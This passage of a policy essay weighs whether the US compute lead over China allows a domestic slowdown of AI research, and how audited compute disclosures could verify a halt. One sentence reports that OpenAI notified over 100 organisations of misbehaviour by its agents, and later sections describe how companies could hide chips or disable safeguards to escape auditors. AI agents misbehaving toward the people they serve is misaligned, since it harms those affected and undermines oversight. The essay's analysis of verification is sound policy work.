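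At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump seems to see a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States should keep its lead. Xi's position fits an assurance game better, but it is weak evidence of what China would do, because any country that is behind benefits if the one ahead slows down.

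### Whether a compute lead makes slowing affordable

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down without losing its advantage. In Parrack's view, the country's lead of a few months in research matters less than its nine-to-one advantage in AI compute, which would take China years to close.

A leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers in parallel, but the gains diminish, so Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. The US company could therefore match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It could instead pull ahead by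 using twice the rival's research compute.

The national advantage in compute also affects how widely each country can use AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China. Parrack suggests using some of that remaining compute to run AI systems that defend against cyberattacks.

Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might add little delay, because rushing causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to forced pauses and cancelled a release in 2026, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Slowing down would also give US companies time to improve their security. Parrack calls the present US lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model or its algorithms overnight.

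Parrack raises three objections. China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might fail, and the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind.

Pooling chips in one company could matter a great deal for China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one company. It judged that China had enough to match the largest US training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030, which would be harder for China to match. Suppose China put all its compute into one company while four US companies shared the American total equally. Each US company would have 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese one, and by the square-root rule its research would be 1.5 times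 as fast, a smaller advantage than 1.9.

Export controls seem to be working for now. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, though he has a political interest in saying so. Other estimates of the lead are similar to Parrack's. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months in models.

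Parrack's argument supports slowing down more than stopping. If the United States were six months ahead and halted for a year while China continued at its usual speed, China would end up six months ahead. If US research then restarted at 1.9 times China's speed, it would need nearly seven months to catch up. It could take longer if China's better models had sped up Chinese research in the meantime.

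The AI Futures Project instead sees the short research lead as a reason for an international deal. It doesn't expect whoever is winning the race to be far ahead, or to slow down alone to reduce the danger. If making superintelligence safe takes many years, a six-month lead isn't long enough. The two arguments are compatible, because a compute advantage could allow a domestic slowdown while governments negotiate. Lifland and colleagues likewise think it may be good to start with domestic rules and then expand them internationally.

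Anthropic thinks the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it defends its compute advantage. A large advantage gives China a reason to negotiate, but tighter chip controls could convince China's leaders that any deal would lock in their disadvantage. Anthropic also benefits commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

### How verified compute disclosures would work

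A joint halt requires each side to check what the other is doing. Lifland proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, which are audited reports of how a company uses its compute. Larsen and Dean's cap on capability research also relies on these reports. A company could use them to prove to its rivals that it had cut its capability research, giving them the kind of reassurance that players in an assurance game need.

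The auditors would have to establish two things: that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other chips they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips depends on both, including rules that don't mention compute:

| Rule | What auditors have to rule out |
| --- | --- |
| A waiting period before a model can help with research | The company runs the model on hidden chips, or gets the research done through a version sold to customers |
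| Approval before large training runs | A run takes place in an unmonitored data centre |
| Required safeguards | The company switches the safeguards off on hidden chips |

A full stop that leaves existing models in use needs disclosures too, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to do research.

Disclosures also make it possible to slow research between training runs, which limits the buildup of unused algorithms. Larsen and Dean's cap might gain a year, which they want governments to use to set up Plan A or a halt like MIRI's.

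Hidden chips are a serious weakness because even a small number can support a lot of research. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If it claimed to have stopped but secretly kept using 5% of its total compute for this work, it would have less than a twelfth of its former research compute. By the square-root rule, it would still do research at 28% of its former speed. Auditors could therefore account for 95% of the company's chips and still miss this research.

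Some research also needs very little compute. A scientist may think of a better training method during a halt and test it only after the restart. Disclosures also measure how much work a company does rather than how dangerous that work is, so two companies can report identical figures even if one protects its models well and the other leaves them open to theft. Disclosures can therefore help confirm that a halt has begun, but assessors would still have to estimate whether the allowance had run out.

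Checking another country is harder than checking a company at home. American auditors can't enter Chinese data centres without permission, and China would presumably want the same access in return. josefely surveys ways to verify a slowdown with and without the other country's cooperation. Without that cooperation, a government would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, which are more likely to find a large data centre than the few hidden chips that could keep research going.
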